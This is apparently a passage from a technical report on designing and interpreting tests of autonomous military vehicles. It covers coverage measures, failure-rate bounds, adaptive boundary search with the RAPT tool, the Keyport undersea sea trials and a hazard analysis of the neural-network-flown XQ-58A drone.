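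The safest remedy is to freeze the software for the whole test. If that isn't possible, the team can test every version under the same set of conditions and spread each version's remaining runs across all the factors. This keeps the effect of an update separate from the effect of the weather.

Analysts can also give less weight to results from older versions. Freeman and colleagues describe this approach for combining developmental and operational tests of Stryker armored vehicles. Suppose an old version of the undersea vehicle's software succeeded in 36 of 40 missions and the new one in 7 of 12:

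| Weight of the old results | Combined result | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 43 of 52 | 83% |
| One quarter | 16 of 22 | 73% |
| None | 7 of 12 | 58% |

The estimate depends heavily on the weight. The team can choose the weight by judging how much the system has changed, or estimate it from the data with a method that takes much more computing. With only 12 new missions, the data contain little information about the right weight, so the team should report how the estimate changes as the weight varies.

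A program can make this assumption true by freezing the software and maintaining the hardware. If it keeps retraining a network, the average performance and the effects of the factors may change from one version to the next.

### The system responds to the recorded factors

Aerospace engineers know that airspeed and altitude affect how an aircraft flies. Porter and colleagues point out that testers lack this kind of knowledge about a black-box system, because a useful signal often occurs together with an irrelevant one. Their example is a car that learns to detect the edge of the road. In many places the ground rises at the edge, for instance at a curb, and the car may learn to detect the rise instead. The testers would then record "road edge" as the factor when the car was responding to elevation. The car would perform well on every road with a curb but would drive off a cliff, where the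 ground drops at the edge.

Sarkar planted a similar shortcut in simple images. During training, each shape always appeared in its own range of horizontal positions, so a network could use position to guess the shape. The training images also showed only a few of the 40 possible orientations. The network identified 49.9% of shapes correctly in a balanced test. The analysis detected both problems, but the F-statistic for position was only 2.1, compared with 45.9 for orientation. Sarkar used 5,000 test images, and an effect that small could easily go undetected in a live test with 128 runs.

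The two problems explained the failure, but training on images that targeted them helped less than training on the same number of images chosen randomly from the full range of conditions. Targeted training raised accuracy to 79.0%, and random selection raised it to 82.4%.

A simulator can also confound factors. Sarkar compared a correct image generator with one in which changing the drawing style also changed object size by up to 30%. With the faulty generator, the F-statistic for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1 and the F-statistic for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6. An analyst who did not know about the fault would have concluded that style mattered more than size.

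Randomization offers strong protection against unlisted factors, even those nobody knows about. Suppose the water is murky in 30% of the undersea team's 128 missions, murky water lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points, and nobody records it. If the team runs the missions in random order, the share of murky missions will typically differ by about 8 percentage points between the two levels of a factor. This shifts the factor's estimated effect by about 1.6 points, and the usual margin of error already allows for such chance differences.

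However, randomization cannot separate things that always occur together. Suppose divers leave drag marks in the sand whenever they lay a dummy mine, and the network learns to detect the marks. Placing the mines at random does not help, because the marks move with them. The team would have to make some marks without mines and lay some mines without marks.

The analysis may also count a network's consistent reaction to something nobody recorded as random error. When Wan and Wang reran the failed tests on the Qwen models, about 90% failed again, while only 0.3–0.6% of comparable passed tests changed their result. At sea, two missions with the same settings produce different images, and a network may consistently fail on one of them. Engineers can check for this by rerunning the software on the recorded images, then changing one feature at a time.

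Porter and colleagues want to repair designed testing for such systems. They recommend that testers first model how the system makes decisions, using its design if the rules are readable or experiments if it is a neural network. Testers can then choose factors that are causes in the model, and use surprising results to correct it. These results include unexpected successes, which show that the testers do not understand what the system is responding to.

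For a neural network, testers should treat this assumption as a hypothesis. A well-randomized test can show that performance differs between two sets of conditions. But to find out which feature the network responds to, testers also have to separate the features that normally occur together.

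## When the factor space is too large to cover

To separate features that normally occur together, a team has to add factors to its test plan, such as drag marks with and without mines. Each new factor enlarges a space that is usually already too large to test in full. Whether the team can still claim to have covered that space depends on how it defines coverage.

### Three meanings of "covered"

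*Exhaustive coverage* means the team has run every combination of the listed levels. A covering array of strength t provides *t-way coverage*, which requires only that the runs include every combination of levels for each set of t factors. *Proximity coverage* means every possible condition, including those between the listed levels, lies within a stated distance of a run.

Suppose every factor ranges from 0 to 1 and has ten levels, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. For proximity coverage, the team wants every condition to be within 0.05 of some run on every factor.

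| Type of coverage | Runs for 6 factors | Runs for 20 factors |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 1,000,000 | 10²⁰ |
| All pairs of levels | At most 728 | At most 981 |
| All triples of levels | At most 9,899 | At most 13,940 |
| Proximity | 1,000,000 | 10²⁰ |

The limits for pairs and triples come from the formula for random runs, and well-built covering arrays need fewer. No design can reduce the figures for proximity coverage, because each run covers a box one tenth as wide as the space on every axis, which with six factors is a millionth of the volume.

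Exhaustive and proximity coverage need the same number of runs here only because each factor has ten levels. If the undersea team ran all 1,024 combinations of its two-level factors, its coverage would be exhaustive, but every run would be at a depth of 20 or 80 meters, so none would be near 50.

A single coverage score can hide these differences. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging sets of simulated driving tests, sorts each test into categories along six dimensions. Its score is a weighted average of the share of categories and the share of selected pairs of categories that appear in the tests. With equal weights, a test set that includes every category but only half the selected pairs scores 75%. Two of the dimensions, behavior and failure mode, describe what the car did, so a car that fails in fewer ways could get a lower score on the same scenarios.

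### The size and shape of a failure region

Suppose the vehicle fails in a region that spans one tenth of each factor's range. With six factors, that region fills a millionth of the space, and a team would need about 3 million random runs for a 95% chance of landing in it at least once. With twenty factors, the team would need about 3 × 10²⁰ runs.

Some failure regions take up the same fraction of the factor space however many factors there are. If a fault appears only when three factors are each at one particular level, and every factor has ten levels, it appears in a thousandth of the space whether there are six factors or twenty, because the other factors can take any value. About 3,000 random runs give a 95% chance of finding it. For the same reason, covering arrays grow slowly as factors are added.

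Mathematicians have studied how many points are needed to place at least one in every axis-parallel box above a given volume. For boxes larger than a thousandth of the space, a bound quoted in *A note on minimal dispersion of point sets in the unit cube* (Sosnovec, 2017) implies that about 500,000 points are enough for six factors and 1.7 million for twenty. Sosnovec proved that, for a fixed volume, the number needed eventually grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors, but the point sets in his proof are far too large for a real test.

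These results are less reassuring than they look, because a box that fills a thousandth of a twenty-dimensional space covers 71% of each factor's range if it is equally wide on every axis. Hitting every such box does not help a team find a failure that occurs only within a narrow range of each of the twenty factors.

### The argument against guaranteed coverage

Sparrow and colleagues claim in Institute for Defense Analyses paper P-9116 that designed experiments cannot guarantee coverage. The claim rests on three premises, which support different conclusions.

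The system's behavior depends on its inputs, the contents of its memory, the mission and the actions open to it. Two undersea missions in identical water can differ because the vehicle remembers an obstacle in one of them. Sparrow and colleagues conclude, partly from the number of combinations, that nobody could test even a representative sample of them. That number alone does not support the conclusion. A random poll of 1,000 people has almost the same margin of error in a country of 5 million as in one of 300 million, and the same is true of a random sample of missions.

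Another premise is that performance varies too irregularly for testers to predict it between test points. *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* (Tate and Sparrow, 2018) gives a car tire as a case where prediction works. Nobody can test a tire on every combination of surface, temperature and moisture, but engineers know from physics which of these matter and how, so they can infer the rest from a few well-chosen tests. According to Tate and Sparrow, designed experiments work in a large factor space only if testers know which factors matter, there are not too many of them, performance changes smoothly between test points, and testers know beforehand where it changes rapidly. They expect autonomous systems to fail at least one of these conditions, since no engineering theory predicts how such systems behave. Mission results can still change gradually when a neural network's output does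 not, so the premise is stronger for single decisions than for averages over a mission.

The remaining premise is that testers probably don't know how often each condition will occur in service, even without an enemy. This is the main obstacle to a representative sample, because a team can't draw missions in the right proportions without knowing what they are.

When the factor space is this large and performance can change abruptly anywhere in it, passing every run does not guarantee that a vehicle will work in every condition. Some conditions will always go untried, and the vehicle could fail in one of them. This applies to any method that judges the system only by its results in a limited number of runs, including covering arrays and adaptive search. Such methods can offer a guarantee only if the team adds an assumption, for example that no fault needs more than three factor settings to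 trigger it.

### What a team can still estimate

It does not follow that testing gives no useful estimate. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define the *probability of failure per scenario* for automated cars. In simplified form, for a list of separate conditions, it is:

θ = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Here wᵢ is the share of real missions that take place in condition i, and fᵢ is 1 if the system fails in that condition and 0 if it does not. If a team draws n missions at random in those proportions and sees no failures, it can claim with 95% confidence that θ is below:

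1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Missions without a failure | Upper limit on θ |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

The formula does not depend on the number of factors or assume that performance varies smoothly across them. It assumes that the mix of missions in the test matches the mix in service, but a moderate error is tolerable. If no condition is more than ten times as common in service as in the test, 3,000 missions without a failure still support a limit of 1% on the failure rate. An enemy can exceed that factor of ten by deliberately creating a condition that was rare in the test.

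Live testing cannot establish very low limits, as the last row shows. Sparrow and colleagues point out that the military already fields explosives with an estimated chance of catastrophe below one in a million. Engineers establish those limits by analysis because nobody could run enough tests.

A team can also achieve 100% coverage by some criterion and still not know how likely the system is to fail, as Zhao and colleagues note. They cite a study of large IBM programs in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Finding many such faults may improve reliability less than finding one fault that causes frequent failures. This argument is weaker for a weapon, because an enemy may be able to trigger a rare fault on purpose.

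The number of factors becomes important again when a team wants a separate estimate for each combination. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) divides the space into cells and gives a minimum number of independent tests for each:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error in the estimated success rate and δ is the chance of exceeding it. For an error of 10 percentage points and a 5% chance of exceeding it, n is 185. Estimating the success rate separately for each of the undersea vehicle's 1,024 combinations would then take 189,440 runs, whereas 185 random runs would be enough to estimate the average over all of them. The formula is strictly valid for only one combination at a time, though the source applies it to all of them at once. For the team to be 95% confident in all 1,024 estimates together, the standard correction raises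 the number to 532 runs per combination, or almost 545,000 in all.

Tate and Sparrow go further than P-9116 and write that testers cannot "statistically characterize performance over the entire state space" with designed experiments. They are right if "characterize" means predicting the result in every condition, but designed experiments can estimate average performance over a known mix of conditions.

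### What adaptive search saves

P-9116 recommends searching the space efficiently for problem areas, but acknowledges that this may not be enough. Mullins and colleagues, who developed RAPT, reached a similar view after finding that their search needed far more runs to cover the boundaries with three inputs than with two. They concluded that the search could not avoid exponential growth.

Two small test functions cannot establish a growth rate, but geometry gives a reason to expect one. Dividing each of d axes into w parts creates wᵈ cells. A boundary has one dimension fewer than the space, so it can pass through about wᵈ⁻¹ of them. A search has to deal with these cells even if it ignores all the others.

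*S2* (2015), which describes a program that finds boundaries by repeatedly halving the path between a success and a failure, gives the best achievable rates for a broad class of boundaries. After n runs chosen in advance, the error in the map of successes and failures falls in proportion to n^(−1/d). With adaptive runs it falls in proportion to n^(−1/(d−1)). Ignoring constants, reducing the error to 10% takes this many runs:

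| Factors | Runs chosen in advance | Adaptive runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁹ |

Adaptive search therefore reduces the number of tests as much as removing one factor would. With two factors, this is a large reduction. On a grid of 225 points, the program located all 68 points next to the boundary with an average of 89 tests. With twenty factors, even a tenfold reduction makes no practical difference. However, these rates describe the hardest boundaries in the class. If only three of the twenty factors affect the result, a search that detects this can need far fewer tests.

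### Fewer factors or smaller modules

Screening out weak factors gives the largest reduction. If each factor has ten levels, going from twenty factors to six cuts the number of combinations from 10²⁰ to a million. But the team may drop a factor that matters only in unusual conditions. Suppose a second vehicle nearby causes the undersea vehicle to fail only when the water is deep, the seabed is rocky and the jamming is on. In a typical 32-run screening test, two of the 16 runs with a second vehicle would fail, and none of the 16 without one. Even if the second vehicle made no difference, both failures would fall in the same group of 16 runs 48% of the time, so the analysts would probably drop the factor.

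When modules are tested separately, the numbers of runs they need are added instead of multiplied. If ten two-level factors affect the vehicle's recognition software and ten others affect its route planner, testing each module exhaustively takes 1,024 + 1,024 = 2,048 runs, compared with 1,048,576 for the whole system. But the planner also receives the recognition software's output. If that output consists of 30 yes-or-no facts, the planner has more than a billion possible inputs, about a thousand times the number of factor combinations for the whole system. For this reason, Mullins and colleagues argue that splitting up the problem makes it worse.

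The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems nevertheless recommends testing isolated components first, because a complete system has too many interactions to test. The two positions are compatible if the team uses module tests to find faults cheaply and does not assume that a vehicle works because its modules passed. Sparrow and colleagues describe two crashes in which Tesla cars in Autopilot mode hit stationary fire trucks at 60 mph. Each part may have worked as its designers intended, since the software ignored radar returns from stationary objects to avoid constant false alarms and left those objects to the driver.

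### Many cheap runs, then a few faithful ones

The guidebook advises teams to begin with large batches of simple simulations, drop the conditions in which the system clearly succeeds or fails, and use the more realistic tests for the rest. If the realistic test results differ from the simulations, the team should fix the model and repeat the earlier runs, which can be expensive late in the program.

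The guidebook also states that fast simulation can examine a system over "trillions of scenarios". That depends on how fast the vehicle's software can run, and the guidebook warns that some decision-making software works properly only in real time. If each simulated mission takes two hours to run, ten thousand simulators would complete 120,000 missions a day and need about 23,000 years to complete a trillion.

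The greater danger is that a simulator error leads the team to drop the wrong conditions. If the simulator wrongly shows the vehicle succeeding in rough water, the team will drop rough water, and the remaining live missions won't reveal the mistake. The team can set aside some live missions to check dropped conditions, but this is expensive. If the simulator is wrong about 1% of the dropped conditions, the team needs about 300 live missions, chosen at random from those conditions, to have a 95% chance of finding even one error.

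### A narrower envelope or a monitor

A commander can also restrict the conditions in which the vehicle may operate. Halving the range of every factor leaves less than a millionth of a twenty-dimensional space, but proximity coverage at the same spacing would still take 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, runs. Fixing factors at one value reduces the number of runs more than narrowing their ranges does, but it makes the vehicle less useful if the mission requires the excluded conditions. The vehicle or its supervisor must also recognize when conditions leave the permitted envelope, and that ability needs testing too.

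A program can instead simplify the vehicle, because the P-9116 argument does not apply to systems with few inputs. But Sparrow and colleagues warn that this advantage disappears as developers add sensors and let the software control more of the vehicle.

A runtime assurance monitor can take over if the system is about to do something unsafe. Suppose a monitor makes the undersea vehicle climb whenever its height above the seabed and its rate of descent indicate a collision. Testing every combination of ten heights and ten descent rates takes 100 runs, however complicated the planning software is. The guidebook says that a validated monitor reduces the evidence needed about the rest of the system, because the question becomes whether the vehicle stays within defined limits.

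The monitor can enforce only defined limits, and the guidebook describes defining a safety boundary in many dimensions as a significant challenge. The monitor also uses computing power and needs its own verification. Its benefit depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the main software. If the planner gives a dangerous command in 1% of missions and the monitor independently misses 1% of those commands, one mission in 10,000 ends in a collision. If the same faulty sonar reading causes both the dangerous command and the monitor's failure to catch it every time, the rate stays at one in 100. Preventing collisions with the seabed also does not help the vehicle find mines.

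### Comparing the methods

The table compares the ways of choosing runs. In it, k is the number of factors, v is the number of levels per factor, t is the strength of a covering array, and w is the number of parts into which a search divides each axis.

| Method | What drives the number of runs | Claim it supports | Claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive testing | All combinations of levels, vᵏ | The system works in every listed combination, if results are repeatable | The system works between the levels or when an unlisted factor changes |
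| Designed experiment | The number of effects in the model, the smallest effect that matters and the random variation | Average performance and the effect of each factor, with margins of error | No combination causes a failure |
| Covering array | Mainly vᵗ, and only the logarithm of k | No combination of t or fewer listed levels always causes a failure, if every run passes | The failure rate, or the absence of faults that need more conditions or occur by chance |
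| Space-filling design with a surrogate model | How sharply the response changes and how many factors affect it, up to wᵏ for proximity coverage | Predictions of the simulator's results, if new simulated runs confirm them | Real performance without live data, or the absence of narrow failure regions |
| Adaptive search | The extent of the boundaries, up to about wᵏ⁻¹ | The location of the boundaries it found | The average failure rate, or the absence of other boundaries |
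| Random runs in the expected mix of missions | The failure rate to rule out, with about 3/θ runs and no failures | An upper limit on the failure rate for that mix | Performance in each separate condition, or against an enemy who changes the mix |

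## Results reported from unmanned defense programs

Some tests of unmanned vehicles do not measure how well the vehicles make decisions. In the planned test of the Navy's Remote Minehunting System, for example, the detection rate would depend mainly on the towed sonar, the seabed and the type of mine. A vehicle could achieve a high detection rate and still turn back too late to reach its recovery point. Reliability tests measure the hours between breakdowns, which depend more on pumps, batteries and connectors than on the vehicle's decisions.

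Methods developed for testing decisions can also be used to test a robot's physical design. Mullins, who helped develop the boundary-search tool RAPT, also used adaptive sampling to study whether AEODRS, a military bomb-disposal robot, could get upright again after tipping over, which depends mainly on its shape, balance and joints.

One way to tell the two kinds of test apart is to ask whether different decision-making software on the same vehicle could have changed the result. Different software could change how much charge an undersea vehicle has left after a mission, because the software picks the route, but not how far a truck slides once its brakes are fully on. Some results depend on both hardware and decisions. A vehicle may miss a mine because the sonar image was blurred or because the software set the search speed too high, and engineers need the logs to find out which.

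### Preparing for sea trials at Keyport

RAPT's developers at the Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) took the tool to the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Keyport, Washington, on November 14–17, 2017, to test whether performance boundaries from their simulations would also appear in the water. They used an Iver2, a torpedo-shaped vehicle about 1.5 meters long and weighing about 27 kilograms. It ran APL's own decision-making software in place of a Navy vehicle's software.

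The team started from the simulated 18-factor mission, which Mullins had designed with help from test engineers at Keyport. The vehicle must survey three areas, surface to transmit data during a set period, and return safely. As in the six-factor case, APL deliberately kept the vehicle's decision-making poor.

One weakness was the vehicle's steering method, which treats the goal as pulling the vehicle and each obstacle as pushing it away. The vehicle can get stuck where these forces balance. In one boundary pair, it follows the same path in both missions until it reaches a long barrier, then gets around the barrier in only one of them. Mullins acknowledges that engineers already knew about this weakness. The tide also caused trouble, because the simulated current peaked at 3 meters per second, the vehicle's top speed. An engineer could have predicted without a search that the vehicle could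 at best hold its position against the flow at those times.

The team simplified the mission for the water. Three small obstacles had seldom affected the outcome, so the team dropped the six factors that set their positions. It added the starting battery charge, which made 13 factors in all:

- the start time, which determines the tide
- the start and length of the period for transmitting data
- the positions of the transmission area, one large forbidden area and two long forbidden barriers (eight coordinates)
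- the order of the survey areas
- the starting battery charge.

The team also moved everything closer together so that each run would take less than half an hour. It had no practical way to put large obstacles in the water, and the Iver2 had no sonar to detect them, so the forbidden areas existed only on the map and the software received simulated sonar readings of them. The trial could test how the software picked routes and used energy, but not how well the vehicle detected real objects.

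The simulator successfully ran about 123,000 missions, and the results showed what triggered failures. A vehicle that started with more than 16% charge almost always completed its mission, unless the transmission period ended before it could arrive. Most safety failures, in which a vehicle entered a forbidden area, happened near the waypoints or on the paths between them. A vehicle was likely to enter a forbidden area that lay directly on its path.

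The order of the survey areas was one of the more influential factors in the 18-factor mission, but Mullins lists it among the weak ones in the smaller mission. A team that used the first study to choose factors for the second would have kept one it hardly needed. Dropping a factor that becomes important in the new mission would be more dangerous.

### What happened in the water

The team had only 24 runs at the range. Mullins picked five boundary pairs, each built around a different decision, and planned to run all ten missions twice, leaving four runs in reserve.

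| Pair | Decision | Result in the water |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether to give up a waypoint beside a forbidden area | The vehicle behaved as in the simulation and entered the forbidden area |
| 2 | Whether to skip the second waypoint because a forbidden area is close to it | The predicted decision occurred, but the vehicle finished sooner and with more charge, so its later route differed |
| 3 | Whether to leave the survey early to transmit data in time | Both original missions fell on the same side of the boundary, which appeared after the team adjusted them |
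| 4 | Whether to resume the survey after transmitting | Both original missions fell on the same side. Lowering the starting charge of one revealed the boundary, but the vehicle went home earlier than predicted |
| 5 | Whether to transmit before surveying | Both missions matched the simulation, but unsafe weather allowed only one run of each |

Two simulation errors affected the whole trial. The tidal data, which came from stations near Keyport, had almost no relationship to the real currents. The vehicle also did not move at its simulated speed, although the team had measured its drag, buoyancy and power use in the Chesapeake Bay. Mullins first reports that the vehicle was faster than simulated and later that it was slower.

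Mullins says the combined effect shifted all the boundaries in the same direction, as if the vehicle had more charge and later deadlines. For example, the simulated vehicle might need a starting charge of at least 30% to resume its survey, while the real vehicle needs only 25%. Missions that start at 28% and 32% would then end differently in simulation, but at sea the vehicle would resume its survey in both. The team had foreseen this and prepared versions of pairs 3 and 4 that were farther apart.

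Mullins concludes that the team predicted the behavior in every scenario, either in the original search or in the extra simulations around the chosen missions. This standard is generous, because the extra simulations showed several different behaviors close to some of the missions. Only pairs 1 and 5 fully matched the original predictions.

Five pairs are too few to give a useful success rate for other boundaries. With two matches, the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 85%, and it assumes the pairs were chosen at random, whereas the team chose them partly because it expected to be able to reproduce them. The team left out boundaries caused by intermittent software faults because testing them properly would have needed more range time. Those boundaries might be the most important ones to check for a vehicle about to enter service.

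Two runs of each mission are also too few to show whether its result is repeatable. Mullins and colleagues (2019) show three simulated runs of one scenario that differed only in their random currents and navigation errors. The vehicle completed the mission safely in the first, failed it without breaking a safety rule in the second, and completed it but broke a safety rule in the third. The software planned the vehicle's path without allowing for errors in its estimate of the vehicle's position. If a mission succeeds half the time, two runs will give the same result half the time, and the team could easily mistake that for a stable outcome.

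Pair 1 is the best evidence from the trial. In simulation, the software kept heading for a waypoint too close to a forbidden area, and the real vehicle repeated this safety fault at sea. Pairs 1 and 2, which depended mainly on position, both showed the predicted decision without adjustment, but two of the three pairs that depended on time and charge did not. This difference is plausible because errors in speed and current affect timing and energy more than the layout of the route, but five pairs are too few to establish a pattern.

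Twenty-four pass/fail runs would also have been too few for a designed experiment to reliably detect even a large effect. A two-level factor would have had 12 runs at each level, but detecting a fall in success from 90% to 50% at 95% confidence and 80% power takes about 17. Boundary pairs were therefore a reasonable use of the runs.

The trial led to changes at the range rather than in a Navy vehicle. APL installed RAPT, its simulator, the stand-in software and a database at Keyport for use in designing later tests of undersea vehicles. Mullins advised testers to expect a shift between simulated and real results, and suggested developing a way to measure the shift automatically during a trial and correct the remaining predictions. He also recommended running a second round of simulations around any mission chosen for testing in the water. According to Mullins, this was the first study to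 use search-based testing to generate field tests.

### Collision rules for surface vessels

Testers have also used RAPT to check whether unmanned surface vessels comply with collision regulations, according to an interview with Cara LaPointe of Johns Hopkins in the trade magazine Uncrewed Systems Technology (2023). Her institute paid for a display that helps engineers see where a software change has and has not improved a vehicle's performance. The interview is a developer's account of its own tool and gives no details of the vessels or the runs, so it is evidence that RAPT was used but not of how well it worked.

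Stankiewicz searched in simulation for failures in his own path-planning software for surface vessels, and he also tried the software on the water. International rules specify how two vessels should avoid each other. When their paths cross, for example, one normally gives way and the other holds its course. With three vessels the rules can conflict, because one vessel may have to hold its course for one of the others and give way to the other.

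The water trials tested a 29-foot vessel in six kinds of encounter. In three, one other vessel crossed its path, approached almost head-on or was part of an overtaking maneuver. The other three involved several vessels, and in two of them the rules created conflicting expectations.

He concludes that the planner can work on a real vessel, and the trials support this conclusion. They cannot show how often it would break the rules, because a planner that failed in 30% of such encounters would still get through six without a failure about 12% of the time.

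Stankiewicz designed both the planner and the tests. This made it easier to interpret failures and correct the software, but an independent tester might have thought of encounters he did not. In a Navy program, the testers may have no access to the code, and the contractor may dispute whether an odd maneuver is a fault. His results don't show how well the method works under those conditions.

### A hazard analysis before a flight test

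In July 2023, neural networks trained by reinforcement learning flew an XQ-58A, a jet-powered drone. In *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (2024), Bowers of the Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron and Thomas of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology call it the first flight test in which machine-learned software flew a drone in Group 5, the largest US military class.

Before the flight, a team looked for hazards with *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA). This method needs no test runs and no list of factor levels. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems divides it into four steps:

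1. The team lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. It draws a diagram of which people and machines control what, and what information each of them gets back.
3. For each command, it asks whether a hazard could arise from giving it, not giving it, giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applying it for too long or too short a time.
4. It works out how each unsafe command could come about.

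Bowers and Thomas illustrate the method with a drone that has to land on an aircraft carrier. Its software breaks off the landing although there is too little fuel for another attempt. The software has no measurement of the crosswind at the landing site, so it relies on how much the drone is slipping sideways at altitude. The remote operator has a report that the crosswind is acceptable, expects a normal landing, and does not order the drone to land. The operator and the software have different information, although nothing has broken. A designed experiment could expose this problem if it varied fuel, wind at altitude and wind at the landing site separately, but the planners would first have to realize that both winds mattered.

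For the XQ-58A, the analysts held three sessions with a total length of 11 days, including training. They treated the neural network as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the safeguards around it would cope. They therefore did not have to predict its behavior. Bowers and Thomas report three main findings:

- The flight computer limited the size of each command from the network but did not block unsafe combinations of commands. It also ignored earlier commands, so the network could make the aircraft swing more and more widely while each command stayed within its limit.
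- The aircraft would automatically disable the network at certain altitudes and airspeeds. Testers could not easily change these limits, so they could not test the mechanism without flying to the real ones.
- The remote pilot could see whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the network was not always in control when it was.

The first finding concerns a hazard that comes from two commands interacting, as load and water do in the truck's stopping distance. Limiting each command separately cannot prevent such a hazard.

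The analysts did this work after the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, they found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight test procedures. One concern was that the automatic maneuver for returning control to a person might be unsafe. The aircraft's design was already fixed, so some of the remedies were what Bowers and Thomas call "band-aids". They recommend doing the analysis while engineers can still change the design.

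The 50 issues are concerns that the analysts identified, not failures that occurred in flight. Nobody knows how many would have caused an accident, and another team might have divided the same concerns into 30 issues or 80. According to the guidebook, the quality of the results depends on the participants' skill, and the method does not directly produce probabilities.

Even so, the case shows why a program should not rely only on methods for choosing runs. A covering array or an adaptive search would probably not reveal the pilot's misleading display, because most simulations of the aircraft leave out what the pilot believes. But hazard analysis cannot measure how often the network gives a dangerous series of commands. A team could do the hazard analysis first and use its findings to choose factors and responses. It could then simulate the XQ-58A's network in many conditions, record the size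 of any growing swings, and search for the conditions that cause them.

### How far the published results can be trusted

The same guidebook recommends both statistical test design and boundary search for autonomous systems, and it lists RAPT as a tool for boundary search. Its sections on these methods describe their benefits but give no results from any program. For RAPT, it cites the 2017 article by the tool's developers, Mullins and colleagues, whose results are for mathematical functions. The recommendation may be sound, but it is weak evidence that either method has improved a military vehicle.

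The accounts of RAPT, the surface-vessel planner and the XQ-58A analysis all come from people who worked on them. This is normal for a new method, and Mullins is open about problems such as the wrong tidal data. But his team also wrote the vehicle's software, selected the missions and decided what counted as a successful prediction. An independent team could repeat the trial with a Navy vehicle and record the expected result of each run beforehand.

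Secrecy probably also affects which results become public. An enemy would benefit from knowing how much jamming or current makes a vehicle fail, so programs have good reason to classify those limits. Developers can publish more freely about small research vehicles and stand-in software. DARPA did not say which side won its live dogfights in 2023, and DOT&E now restricts its annual reports. The lack of a public result does not show that a program avoided these methods or that they failed.

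The Keyport trial also had no comparison group. All its missions were generated by RAPT or adapted from ones that were, so nobody can tell whether experienced test engineers would have found the same faults in 24 runs. In simulation, Mullins compared his searches only with other automatic methods. An engineer who knows the vehicle may be a stronger baseline, since they might think of putting a forbidden area beside a waypoint.

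A fair comparison would give engineers and RAPT the same number of runs on software that was new to both and had known faults. Suppose the engineers' tests revealed a fault in 50% of software versions and RAPT's tests in 80%. Detecting that difference at 95% confidence and 80% power would take about 36 versions for each method. With 24 half-hour runs per version, the two methods together would need 1,728 runs, or 864 hours in the water. Testers could run the comparison much more cheaply in a simulator, using old software versions whose faults engineers have since found and fixed.
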